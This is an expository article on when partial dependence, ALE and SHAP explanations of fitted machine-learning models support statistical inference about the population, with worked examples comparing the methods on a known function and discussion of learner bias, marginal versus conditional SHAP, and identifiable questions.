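# Statistical inference from partial dependence, ALE and SHAP explanations of machine-learning models

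## What separates describing a trained model from drawing a statistical inference?

A machine-learning model for tabular data is a function that takes input values, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of heart disease. Random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks often predict more accurately than a classical regression equation, but nobody can see how the prediction depends on age by looking at their thousands of internal numbers. Analysts commonly use three tools to recover this kind of information. Partial dependence (PD) is the average prediction when the analyst sets one input to a chosen value and leaves the others as observed. Accumulated local effects (ALE) average small changes in prediction among nearby observations and add up these averages to form a curve. SHAP takes the difference between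 one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP describe the trained model, but their users mostly want to know about the disease, crop or schoolchildren behind the data. The usual wording makes the two easy to confuse. For instance, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) introduces the partial dependence plot as showing an input's marginal effect "on the target variable in a machine learning model", although the calculation averages predictions and uses no observed outcome. Description requires only the model and some data to run through it, while inference also requires a quantity in the population for the description to estimate and some account of how far off the estimate may be.

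### The statistical vocabulary

The data-generating process is the real process that produces the observations. Statisticians describe it by a joint probability distribution over the inputs, or features, X = (X1, …, Xp), and the outcome Y. This distribution determines the average outcome among all cases with feature values x, f0(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is called the true regression function. Individual outcomes can differ from this average, so two patients with identical measurements can fare differently.

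The learner is the training procedure, and the fitted model, f̂, is the prediction function it returned from one dataset. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) say f̂ can be viewed both as a fixed function and as a random variable, since the same learner would have returned a different function from another sample or with another random seed.

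An estimand is the exact population quantity that an analysis tries to learn. An estimator is the recipe that turns a sample into a guess at it. Bias, in the definition of *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023), is the distance between the average estimate over many samples and the true value. Variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average. For an estimator θ̂ of an estimand θ,

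E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + Var(θ̂),

so the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which the analyst has to estimate from the data. A 95% confidence interval typically runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, and its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which such an interval contains the estimand. Coverage belongs to the procedure. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, list among the well-known misreadings the belief that one particular 95% interval contains the parameter with probability 95%. In a simulation researchers know the target, or can compute it closely, and can simply count: Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, repeated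 their main coverage experiment 10,000 times to see how often the intervals caught it.

A standard error reflects only variance, not bias. If the estimates are normally distributed with a bias of one standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value in about 83% of samples. With a bias of two standard errors, coverage falls to about 48%. More data reduce coverage further whenever the standard error shrinks faster than the bias, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

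### Why a slope has an estimand and a network weight has none

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows a fictional researcher, Laura, who studies how language and mathematical skills are related among students in Portuguese schools. Laura regresses the mathematics grade (0 to 20) on the Portuguese grade and obtains the line 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the Portuguese grade minus its average. If f0 is a straight line, the population has a slope β1, the difference in average mathematics grade per point of Portuguese grade, and 0.77 is an estimate of it. If the errors are also independent with constant variance, the standard error of this estimate is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the square root of the summed squared deviations of the Portuguese grades. Laura's 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91, which implies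 a standard error of about 0.07.

Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all available features, and the mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain must come from the extra features, since the line had only one. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network's weights correspond to nothing in the school population. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data could single out a true value for a given weight.

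The splits of a decision tree are little better as targets for statistical inference. Breiman (2001) reported in *Statistical Modeling* that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and that a small neural network, restarted 100 times from random weights, ended in 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. One could retrain a network many times and compute the spread of a single weight, but there would be no population value for that weight to estimate.

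The advantage of regression depends on the model being correctly specified. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that the usual reading of a slope, as the average difference in the outcome per unit of the feature with all else equal, tacitly assumes that the linear equation is right. When f0 is curved, the fitted slope's estimand becomes the slope of the line that best fits the whole population. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) generalises this idea by replacing a model's parameters with functionals, which are rules that assign a value to any joint distribution of features and outcome, whether or not the model holds. It pairs them with standard errors that don't assume the model holds either.

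Bordt and colleagues describe explanation tools as functionals too. The tools take a function (and often a distribution and a data point) and return something simpler, such as a number or a curve. An analyst can apply the same functional to f̂ and, at least in theory, to f0. The result for f0 can serve as an estimand, which no single model weight can.

### Why anyone wants inference from flexible models

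The debate begins with Breiman's paper, better known by its subtitle, "The Two Cultures". It distinguishes two goals of data analysis, predicting outcomes and learning how nature connects inputs to them, and two ways of pursuing those goals. The data-modelling culture, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, assumes a stochastic model such as linear or logistic regression and estimates its parameters. The algorithmic culture treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a model by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman objected that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", so a significant coefficient in a badly fitting equation may mean very little. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls this objection as a charge of frequent over-interpretation.

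One of Breiman's examples concerns 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 recorded variables. Predicting survival for everybody gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reached 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. The most important variables were 7 and 11 according to the standardised regression coefficients, but 12 and 17 according to the forest. A forest using either 12 or 17 alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism. That is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the difference between the two methods' error rates amounts to about eight patients, and accuracy alone does not provide a confidence interval.

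Bradley Efron wrote in a reply printed with Breiman's paper that the new algorithms must owe their success to some form of biased estimation, for which statistics had little theory. Pruning a tree or penalising large coefficients accepts some bias in return for a larger cut in variance. This improves prediction, but the bias can make a confidence interval unreliable, as the coverage figures above show.

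The gain in accuracy from using a machine-learning model is also sometimes small. In an example from Molnar and colleagues, which uses a public dataset of 918 heart-disease records, a random forest achieves a Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) of 0.125, against 0.130 for logistic regression. An analyst who chooses the forest for this small improvement loses the coefficients and standard errors that logistic regression provides.

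### Four kinds of statement

Laura's example is enough to show how many different claims can hang on one upward-sloping curve.

| What the statement is about | Example |
|---|---|
| This fitted model | "This network predicts higher mathematics grades, on average, when the analyst raises the Portuguese grade in its input." |
| The learner on average | "Networks trained this way on samples of this size predict, on average, higher mathematics grades when the analyst raises the Portuguese grade." |
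| Association in the population | "Students with higher Portuguese grades have higher mathematics grades on average." |
| Cause | "Tutoring students in Portuguese would raise their mathematics grades." |

The statement about this network requires almost no assumptions, because Laura can query the network at will and the only uncertainty comes from averaging over a finite set of students. The statement can be true even if the network predicts badly.

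A statement about the learner covers the networks it would produce from other samples, which nobody has trained. It requires the students to be a random sample from the process, and Laura needs a way to find out how the network would change with another sample. The usual way is to refit, which means training the same learner again on resampled data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) defines the target as the expected explanation over the distribution of fitted models. But refits from a single dataset share many observations, so they resemble one another more than networks trained on fresh samples would, and a naive standard error is too small.

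To infer associations in the population, Laura must also make an assumption about the learner's bias. If a learner can produce only straight lines and f0 is curved, the refits may agree closely and all be wrong in the same places. Freiesleben and colleagues assume an unbiased learner, meaning one whose fitted models average out to the optimal predictor, and they concede that this assumption is strong and untestable. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) separate the same three targets (model, learner and population) for importance scores and recommend approximating f0 with a strong learner selected from several model classes. That should reduce the bias but cannot show that none is left. f0 must also exist wherever the tool evaluates the model. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a person two metres tall who weighs 4 kg. A model will return a prediction for this person, but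 the population contains no average outcome to compare it with.

Even perfect knowledge of f0 would not establish a causal claim. Educated parents might raise both grades, in which case the association would be real but the tutoring would not help with mathematics. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that if a feature's values are randomised and two standard side conditions hold, the feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. School grades are not randomised, and causal claims from observational data require other assumptions, about which variables influence which. *FADO* (2026) therefore distinguishes the average change in the outcome under an intervention from a feature's usefulness for prediction, and estimates the two differently. Bordt and colleagues include causal readings of model explanations in their list of typical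 errors.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over explanation methods to the literature's failure to distinguish two purposes, model audit and scientific inference. In an audit, the analyst studies the model itself, to debug it or to check it against legal or ethical norms. In scientific inference, the analyst uses the model to learn about the phenomenon being modelled. Auditors approach the model sceptically and already have a standard to judge it by. Because scientists hope to learn something new from the model, they have to trust it to some degree, so it should be audited first.

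The same output can be right for auditing a model and wrong for drawing conclusions about the world. If Laura's network has failed to pick up a real association between absences and grades, a flat curve for absences describes the network correctly but is false about students. Similarly, an auditor may want to know that a credit model reacts wildly to an applicant who could not exist, but for a scientist that reaction distorts the inference. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore use a five-step procedure that starts from a question about the phenomenon and derives the tool from it.

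### Effect and importance

A feature's effect is how the prediction changes as the feature changes. PD and ALE curves show the effect's direction and shape in the units of the prediction. A feature's importance is how much the feature contributes, usually summarized as one number. Permutation feature importance (PFI), which goes back to Breiman's work on random forests, is the increase in prediction error when the analyst shuffles the feature's values among the observations. Computing PFI therefore requires observed outcomes, whereas PD and ALE curves require only predictions.

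A model's partial dependence on a feature can be completely flat even when its accuracy depends on that feature. Suppose two independent fair coins are coded 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Raskutti and colleagues use this example for a related purpose. A perfect model's partial dependence on the first coin is flat, because the average prediction is one half whether the analyst sets that coin to 0 or to 1. Yet shuffling the first coin's values raises the model's error rate from zero to one half.

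SHAP is hard to classify as either description or inference. A SHAP value is a signed share of a single prediction, but many analysts average the absolute values over all observations and rank the features by the result. Burk and colleagues distinguish such scores from loss-based ones like PFI because they measure changes in the prediction rather than in its error. If an overfitted model relies on a pure-noise feature, that feature can have a large mean absolute SHAP value, even though shuffling it in held-out data does not change the expected error.

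In the heart-disease example, Molnar and colleagues imagine a researcher who looks at both feature importance scores and an effect curve for age. The scores, from a version of PFI that respects the dependence between features, are highest for the slope of an electrocardiogram segment, the type of chest pain and the cholesterol level, and close to zero for many other features. The age curve rises, with a small bump around 55. Chest pain can rank high because it is a symptom of the disease, so its rank does not mean that a painkiller would cure the disease. The bump may exist in the population or only in this one forest, and the researcher can't tell which from the plotted curve.

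## What do partial dependence, ALE and SHAP calculate?

Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP are each calculated from a distribution of the features and a prediction function f, which can be a fitted model or the true regression function. Below, Xj is the feature of interest, X−j is all the other features, p is the number of features and n is the number of observations.

### Partial dependence and its individual curves

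Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced PD alongside gradient boosting, a method that builds a model from many small decision trees added one after another. At a value x of the feature,

PDj(x) = E[f(x, X−j)].

The expectation runs over the marginal distribution of the other features, which is their joint distribution in the whole population, whatever their relation to Xj. To estimate the curve for the Portuguese grade, Laura would proceed as follows:

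1. Choose a grade, say 12, and write it into every row of the student table, leaving the other columns alone.
2. Run the altered rows through the network and average the n predictions.
3. Repeat for a grid of grades and join the averages.

Many analysts then centre the curve by subtracting its average over the observed values of the feature, because they usually care more about its shape than its level.

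Laura could instead have averaged the predictions only for students whose actual grade is about 12. Friedman considered this and decided against it, because the resulting curve also includes the effects of features correlated with the grade. Suppose f(x) = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.9. When x1 is one unit higher, x2 is on average 0.9 higher, so this conditional average rises with slope 1.9. The PD curve has slope 1, the coefficient of x1 in f.

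If f is the sum of a part that depends on Xj and a part that depends on the other features, PD recovers the Xj part up to an additive constant; if f is their product, it does so up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the curve averages relationships that differ from case to case, and Friedman recommended it only where they do not differ too much. A joint PD surface for two features can show how the relationship with one changes with the other. In a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, Friedman's surface for gallium and zirconium showed that predictions barely depended on either element when the other was at its lowest, and depended on it more as the other increased.

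Friedman also gave a shortcut for tree models. It follows the chosen value down the tree, taking both branches wherever the tree splits on another feature and weighting each by the fraction of training observations that took it. When features are correlated, the result can differ from that of the three-step calculation, because the fractions at each split are computed only from the observations that reached it.

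Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the n curves before averaging them. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve of observation i is f(x, xi,−j), the prediction for that row as x varies, and the PD curve is the mean of the ICE curves. In one of their simulations, the slope of the outcome with respect to X2 is −5 when a third feature is negative and 5 otherwise. A boosted model fitted to 1,000 observations gave a nearly flat PD curve for X2, but its ICE curves formed an obvious cross.

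A milder version of this can occur in real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to median home prices in Boston census tracts, and its PD curve for the age of the homes was almost flat. When they shifted all the ICE curves to start from the same point, the curves diverged by up to about 14% of the observed price range. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with many rooms per home and fall in the others. If the feature does not interact with any other in the model, the shifted curves all coincide. ICE plots therefore show how well an average curve represents the individual cases.

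### ALE: bins, differences, accumulation and centring

Setting every student's grade to 12 creates some students unlike any in the data, and a flexible model's predictions for them may be poor. Apley designed ALE to avoid such predictions without picking up the effects of correlated features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defined the curve and gave the algorithm; the journal version of 2020 has Jingyu Zhu as second author. The estimate takes five steps:

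1. Divide the observed range of the feature into K intervals, with edges z0 < z1 < … < zK at quantiles, so that each interval holds about the same number of observations.
2. For each observation in interval k, make two predictions, one with the feature moved to the upper edge zk and one with it moved to the lower edge zk−1. Leave its other features as observed, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
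3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, with n(k) observations in interval k and k(x) the interval containing x, the estimate before centring is

Σk≤k(x) (1/n(k)) Σi in interval k [f(zk, xi,−j) − f(zk−1, xi,−j)].

For a smooth f the corresponding population quantity is

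ALEj(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj (z, X−j) | Xj = z] dz − c,

where the integral runs from the lower end of the feature's range to x and c is the centring constant. Tree models have no useful derivative, since their predictions move in jumps. Heiß and colleagues therefore define the population curve as the limit of the binned sum when the intervals become ever narrower.

The expectation in the formula is conditional on Xj = z, like the average with slope 1.9 above. But ALE averages differences between two predictions for the same observation, so anything the other features add to both predictions cancels. In Apley's example, f(x) = x1 + x2², moving x1 from zk−1 to zk changes the prediction by zk − zk−1, whatever x2 is. The accumulated curve is therefore a straight line of slope 1, however strongly the features are correlated.

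ALE also usually needs fewer predictions than PD. It requires 2n however many intervals the analyst chooses, whereas PD requires n for every grid point, so a grid of 50 points requires 25 times as many as ALE. But ALE adds up its steps from left to right, so the feature's values need an order. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) lists this as a limitation for categories such as occupation, which the analyst must first put in some sequence.

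### SHAP: dividing up one prediction

PD and ALE produce one curve per feature, whereas SHAP produces p numbers for each case, one per feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley derived it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction.

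The calculation requires a value v(S) for every subset S of the features, namely the prediction one would expect on knowing only those features of the case. With no features known, v(∅) is the average prediction. With all of them known, v is f(x). The SHAP value of feature j is

φj(x) = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in the expected prediction when one learns feature j after learning those in S. The weight is the share of all p! possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, each one comes first in half the orderings, so both weights are one half. With three, a feature has weight 1/3 for coming first, 1/3 for coming last, and 1/6 for following each of the other two alone.

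Shapley showed that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all features) − v(∅), which here is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them receive equal shares.
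- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- Linearity: if the value function is a weighted sum of two others, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares from those two.

Lundberg and Lee worked from a related set of three properties. One of them, consistency, means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, that feature's share cannot fall.

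The number of subsets doubles with each feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so software usually approximates the sum or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. A simple approximation draws a random ordering of the features and a random row from the data. It then replaces the row's values one at a time, in that order, with those of the case under study, and records how much the prediction changes when feature j is replaced. The average change over many draws approaches φj. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP obtains φj for all p features together from a weighted linear regression over subsets.

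### Marginal and conditional SHAP

A model trained on ten features cannot predict from four, so v(S) depends on how one fills in the rest. The two main choices are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(xS, X−S)],

conditional: v(S) = E[f(xS, X−S) | XS = xS].

Marginal SHAP draws the missing features from their distribution in the whole population, as PD does, so for a single feature, marginal v({j}) is the PD curve at xj. Conditional SHAP draws the missing features from cases that share the known values. Some authors call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and proposed the marginal one as an approximation that is exact if the features are independent.

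Marginal and conditional filling differ most clearly when the model does not use a feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider f(x) = x1 with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2. With marginal filling, knowing x2 alone leaves the expected prediction at 1/2, so x2 receives 0 and x1 receives the whole 1/2. With conditional filling, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so v({2}) is 1. Feature x2 then adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 1/4, which is the same as x1 receives.

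Conditional SHAP can give a non-zero value to a feature that the model doesn't use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains that this is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axioms concern the value function v, not the model f, and a feature missing from f can still change a conditional v. In the paper's example, a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. The paper also concludes that the uniqueness result for Shapley values is of limited use in practice, because it applies only once v has been chosen, and different choices give very different answers.

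Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one in general, because a program's inputs cause its output and setting some inputs by hand doesn't change the distribution of the others. This argument is only about the program, so it requires no assumptions about causes in the outside world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice should depend on the purpose. They used survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index as an input. Marginal SHAP assigned body mass index a value of zero, while conditional SHAP assigned it a nonzero value because it is correlated with features in the model, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional SHAP could therefore reveal a model's hidden reliance on an attribute its developers had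 left out.

Chen and colleagues tested the usefulness of marginal and conditional SHAP in two ways, and the second test is more informative for anyone interested in the population. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted log-odds of default fell much further when marginal SHAP determined the ranking. This result was close to guaranteed. In a model that is linear in the log-odds, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the amount that setting the feature to its mean removes from the log-odds. In the second test, they took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes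 than ranking by marginal SHAP. Part of this advantage must come from the lasso dropping correlated features, because they also found that an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, spreads the credit even without conditional SHAP.

Conditional SHAP also requires the analyst to model the conditional distributions, which are unknown. Estimating them from matching rows in the data fails with continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a case's values occurs only once in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that case, so all features receive equal shares whatever the model does. Marginal SHAP doesn't require modelling these distributions, but like PD it evaluates f at combinations of feature values that may never occur.

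Readers cannot tell from the word "SHAP" alone which version an author used. Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report that the marginal version now dominates recent work and the most widely used software, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

### One known function, several answers

Estimation error plays no part in the following comparison. Let

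f(x) = x1 + x1·x2,

with both features standard normal and correlation 0.9. There is no noise and no training, and f is known everywhere. Two facts about this distribution are enough for all the results. The mean of X1·X2 is 0.9, so the average prediction is also 0.9. And among cases with X1 = z, X2 averages 0.9z.

**Partial dependence.** Fix x1 and average over X2, whose overall mean is zero:

PD1(x1) = x1 + x1·E[X2] = x1.

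This curve already averages zero, so centring doesn't change it. Its value at x1 = 2 is 2. The ICE curves it averages are straight lines through the origin with slope 1 + x2, and about 16% of them slope downwards.

**ALE.** The derivative of f with respect to x1 is 1 + x2, which averages 1 + 0.9z among cases with X1 = z. Accumulating from zero gives x1 + 0.45x1². (Any other starting point only adds a constant.) The mean of this expression is 0.45, because X1² averages 1, so the centred curve is

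ALE1(x1) = x1 + 0.45(x1² − 1).

At x1 = 2 this is 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 3.35. Apley's 2016 text gives the ALE curve of x1·x2 for correlation ρ as ρ(x1² − 1), which is twice what its definition implies. Grömping's formula for normally distributed features with an interaction includes the factor of one half.

**Marginal SHAP.** The four values are v(∅) = 0.9, v({1}) = x1, v({2}) = E[X1] + x2·E[X1] = 0 and v({1,2}) = x1 + x1·x2. Feature 1 adds x1 − 0.9 if it comes first and x1 + x1·x2 if it comes second. The average of the two is

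φ1(x) = x1 + (x1·x2 − 0.9)/2.

At x1 = 2 the result depends on x2. It is 2 + (2 − 0.9)/2 = 2.55 when x2 = 1, and 2 + (5 − 0.9)/2 = 4.05 when x2 = 2.5. Both values of x2 are realistic, since about 95% of cases with x1 = 2 have an x2 between 0.95 and 2.65.

For **conditional SHAP**, v({1}) = x1 + 0.9x1² and v({2}) = 0.9x2 + 0.9x2², while v(∅) and v({1,2}) stay the same. At x1 = 2, the first feature's SHAP value is 3.45 when x2 = 1 and 1.91 when x2 = 2.5.

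| Result for feature 1 at x1 = 2 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred PD | 2 | 2 |
| Centred ALE | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Marginal SHAP | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Conditional SHAP | 3.45 | 1.91 |

As x2 increases, the marginal SHAP value of x1 rises because x2 multiplies x1 in the product, while the conditional value falls. When x2 = 2.5, the expected value of x1 is about 2.25, so learning that x1 is only 2 lowers the expected prediction from 7.875 to 7, and conditional SHAP assigns most of the credit to x2.

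PD and ALE differ because they average over different cases. At x1 = 2, half the weight in the PD average falls on negative values of x2, which occur in only about 2 of every 100,000 cases with x1 = 2. ALE uses only cases near each value of x1, and those with a high x1 mostly have a high x2 and therefore a steep slope. The height of the ALE curve is hard to interpret because it adds up slopes from different groups. The curve rises by 3.8 from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2, but for a case with x2 = 1.8, which is typical at x1 = 2, the same increase in x1 would raise the prediction by 5.6. The slope at a single point is easier to interpret. At x1 = 2 it is 2.8, which is the average rate of change in the prediction among cases with that value of x1.

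Grömping considers the squared term in the ALE curve a flaw, since a main-effect plot should not include part of an interaction because the features are correlated. The function in the example equals the product x1(1 + x2), so PD recovers the factor x1, as Friedman's rule predicts. ALE has this property only when the factors depend on independent features. Apley had already defended the squared term, using the example f(x) = x1·x2. When x1 and x2 have a strong positive correlation, the slope in x1 is mostly positive where x1 is positive and mostly negative where x1 is negative. The U-shaped ALE curve shows this, while the PD curve is flat. Apley also called the debate "largely academic", because nobody should read a main effect alone when interactions are strong. Grömping's objection is convincing if the aim is to split f into separate terms, but less so if the aim is to describe how predictions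 change among the cases that exist.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give an exact link between PD and marginal SHAP. They write f as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on, with constraints that make the decomposition unique. PD is then the constant plus the feature's main effect. Marginal SHAP is the main effect plus half of every pair term that involves the feature, a third of every three-way term, and so on. These parts can cancel. For example, if f = x1 + x2 + 2x1·x2 and the features are standardised with a correlation of 0.3, then at x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7 the first feature has a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. A SHAP value of zero for one case is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no influence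 on its prediction.

When f is additive, that is, when f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gp(xp), PD, ALE and marginal SHAP all give gj(xj) minus its mean, however strongly the features depend on one another. Averaging over the other features, as PD does, only adds a constant to gj. The differences in ALE cancel every term except gj. In marginal SHAP, feature j adds gj(xj) − E[gj(Xj)] to every subset, so the weights do not affect the result. Conditional SHAP can still differ. With f(x) = x1 and the same two normal features as before, it gives 0.45x2 to the second feature, which does not appear in the function.

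If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal averages are the same, so the centred PD and ALE curves agree even if the features interact. The two versions of SHAP also agree with each other. In the worked example with zero correlation, the PD and ALE curves are both x1, but the SHAP value is x1 + x1·x2/2, which still varies among cases with the same x1. PD and ALE curves for a known function can therefore differ only if the feature both interacts with and depends on other features. More data will not remove such a difference, so a researcher who wants to estimate "the effect" of a feature has to choose which of these quantities to estimate.

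## When does a curve taken from a model estimate a fact about the population?

Applying PD, ALE or SHAP to the true regression function f0 instead of the fitted model f̂ gives a property of the population, and the result for f̂ becomes an estimate of it. Molnar and colleagues define the population version of PD in this way:

PD(x; f0) = E[f0(x, X−j)].

This is the usual PD average with f0 in place of f̂. Nobody can calculate it from real data, since f0 is unknown, but it is the target against which the plotted curve's error is defined.

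### An unbiased learner gives an unbiased curve

A learner is unbiased for f0 if, at every combination of feature values, the models it would produce from different training samples average out to f0. Molnar and colleagues prove that the PD curve is then unbiased too. Write EF for the average over those fitted models and EX for the average over the other features. Then

EF[PD(x; f̂)] = EF[EX[f̂(x, X−j)]] = EX[EF[f̂(x, X−j)]] = EX[f0(x, X−j)] = PD(x; f0).

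The proof swaps the order of the two averages and then replaces the average model with f0. Fubini's theorem permits the swap if, for example, the predictions are bounded, a condition that Molnar and colleagues state in the full proof. Random forests meet this condition whenever the outcomes are bounded, because they predict averages of training outcomes.

The proof uses only the fact that PD averages predictions. It also covers ALE with fixed intervals and the SHAP values of a given case, because these are weighted sums of predictions or of averages of predictions. It does not cover mean absolute SHAP. If f0 does not depend on a feature, the feature's marginal SHAP values under f0 are all zero, but the values from fitted models scatter around zero, so their absolute values have a positive average.

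Let b(x) = EF[f̂(x)] − f0(x) be the learner's bias at x. By the same calculation, the bias of the PD curve is EX[b(x, X−j)], the average of the learner's bias over the points at which PD evaluates the model. An unbiased learner therefore gives an unbiased curve, but a biased learner can too, because biases of opposite sign can cancel. Centring the curve removes any bias that is the same everywhere.

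### Why the premise often fails and nobody can test it directly

The learners used in practice are rarely unbiased. Regularisation, such as penalising large coefficients, is a deliberate source of bias, which carries over to the curve. If the lasso shrinks a slope of 1 to 0.8 on average, the slope of the PD curve also averages 0.8.

Small samples have a similar effect on tree-based models. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, and with few data each leaf covers a wide range of feature values. If the outcome rises with a feature, the prediction is too high at the feature's lowest values, because the other cases in the leaf have higher values, and too low at its highest values for the opposite reason. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) report this kind of flattening at the edges of random forests' PD curves in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

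More data reduce the flattening, but not if the model class is wrong. Suppose f0(x) = x1² and X1 is distributed symmetrically around zero. The best straight line through this population is flat, so a linear regression fitted to a million cases will have an almost flat PD curve, even though the population PD curve is a parabola.

Testing for bias directly would require f0. Test error doesn't isolate bias, because for squared error its expected value is the sum of the spread of outcomes among cases with identical features, the learner's squared bias, and the learner's variance. Laura's network, which predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese students, has a test error of 8.9. Refitting the network would indicate how much of this is variance. To separate the other two parts, Laura would need many students with identical features, but hardly any share all 32 recorded attributes.

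Holdout data can still expose some bias. If refitted networks repeatedly predict grades that are too high for students with many absences, the average residual in that group will show it. But this check can't establish that the predictions are unbiased at every point. Combinations of features that never occur have no residuals to check, which is why Molnar and colleagues consider the assumption of unbiasedness critical or even unreasonable outside the range of the data.

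### From a question to a curve in five steps

Molnar and colleagues ask what an existing tool could estimate, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues start from a question about the world. They formalise the question, check that it could be answered from the best possible model, design a tool to extract the answer, estimate it from data, and quantify the uncertainty.

Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. The formal version of her question asks for the expected mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade, E[Y | XP], where XP is the Portuguese grade. This formalisation picks one meaning of "relate", which could also have meant a comparison of students who are alike in everything except Portuguese, or the effect of tutoring.

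The network uses all the features, not just the Portuguese grade, so Laura has to check that she could answer her question from the optimal version of it, meaning the one that is best under the loss function used in training. Freiesleben and colleagues list what the optimal model predicts under four common losses.

| Loss function | Optimal prediction for a case with features x |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of the outcome given x |
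| Absolute error | Median of the outcome given x |
| 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one) | Most probable class given x |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) | Probability of each class given x |

Only squared error always leads to f0. For yes/no outcomes coded 1 and 0, the probability of "yes" is also the mean, so a model trained to predict probabilities estimates f0 too. The other two losses can give different curves. If medical costs follow an exponential distribution at every x, the median is 69% of the mean, and a perfect model trained on absolute error has a PD curve with 69% of the correct height and slope. For 0–1 loss, suppose that 10% of students with good Portuguese grades fail mathematics and 40% of those with poor ones do. If the Portuguese grade is the only feature, the optimal classifier predicts a pass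 for everybody, so its curve is flat.

Laura trained the network on squared error, so its ideal version is f0. Averaging f0 over all students who share a Portuguese grade gives their expected mathematics grade:

E[Y | XP] = E[f0(X) | XP].

The answer therefore follows from f0 and the distribution of the other features at each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a question identifiable.

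The tool is the right-hand side of this equation with f̂ in place of f0. It is the conditional average that Friedman rejected for PD because it includes the effects of correlated features. Those effects belong in the answer to Laura's question, which is about students as they are, and students with different Portuguese grades also differ in other ways. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the tool to be continuous, so that a nearly optimal model gives a nearly correct answer. The conditional average more than meets this requirement, because averaging can cancel errors but cannot enlarge them. The curve's mean squared error over the student population is therefore never larger than the model's mean squared error as an estimate of f0.

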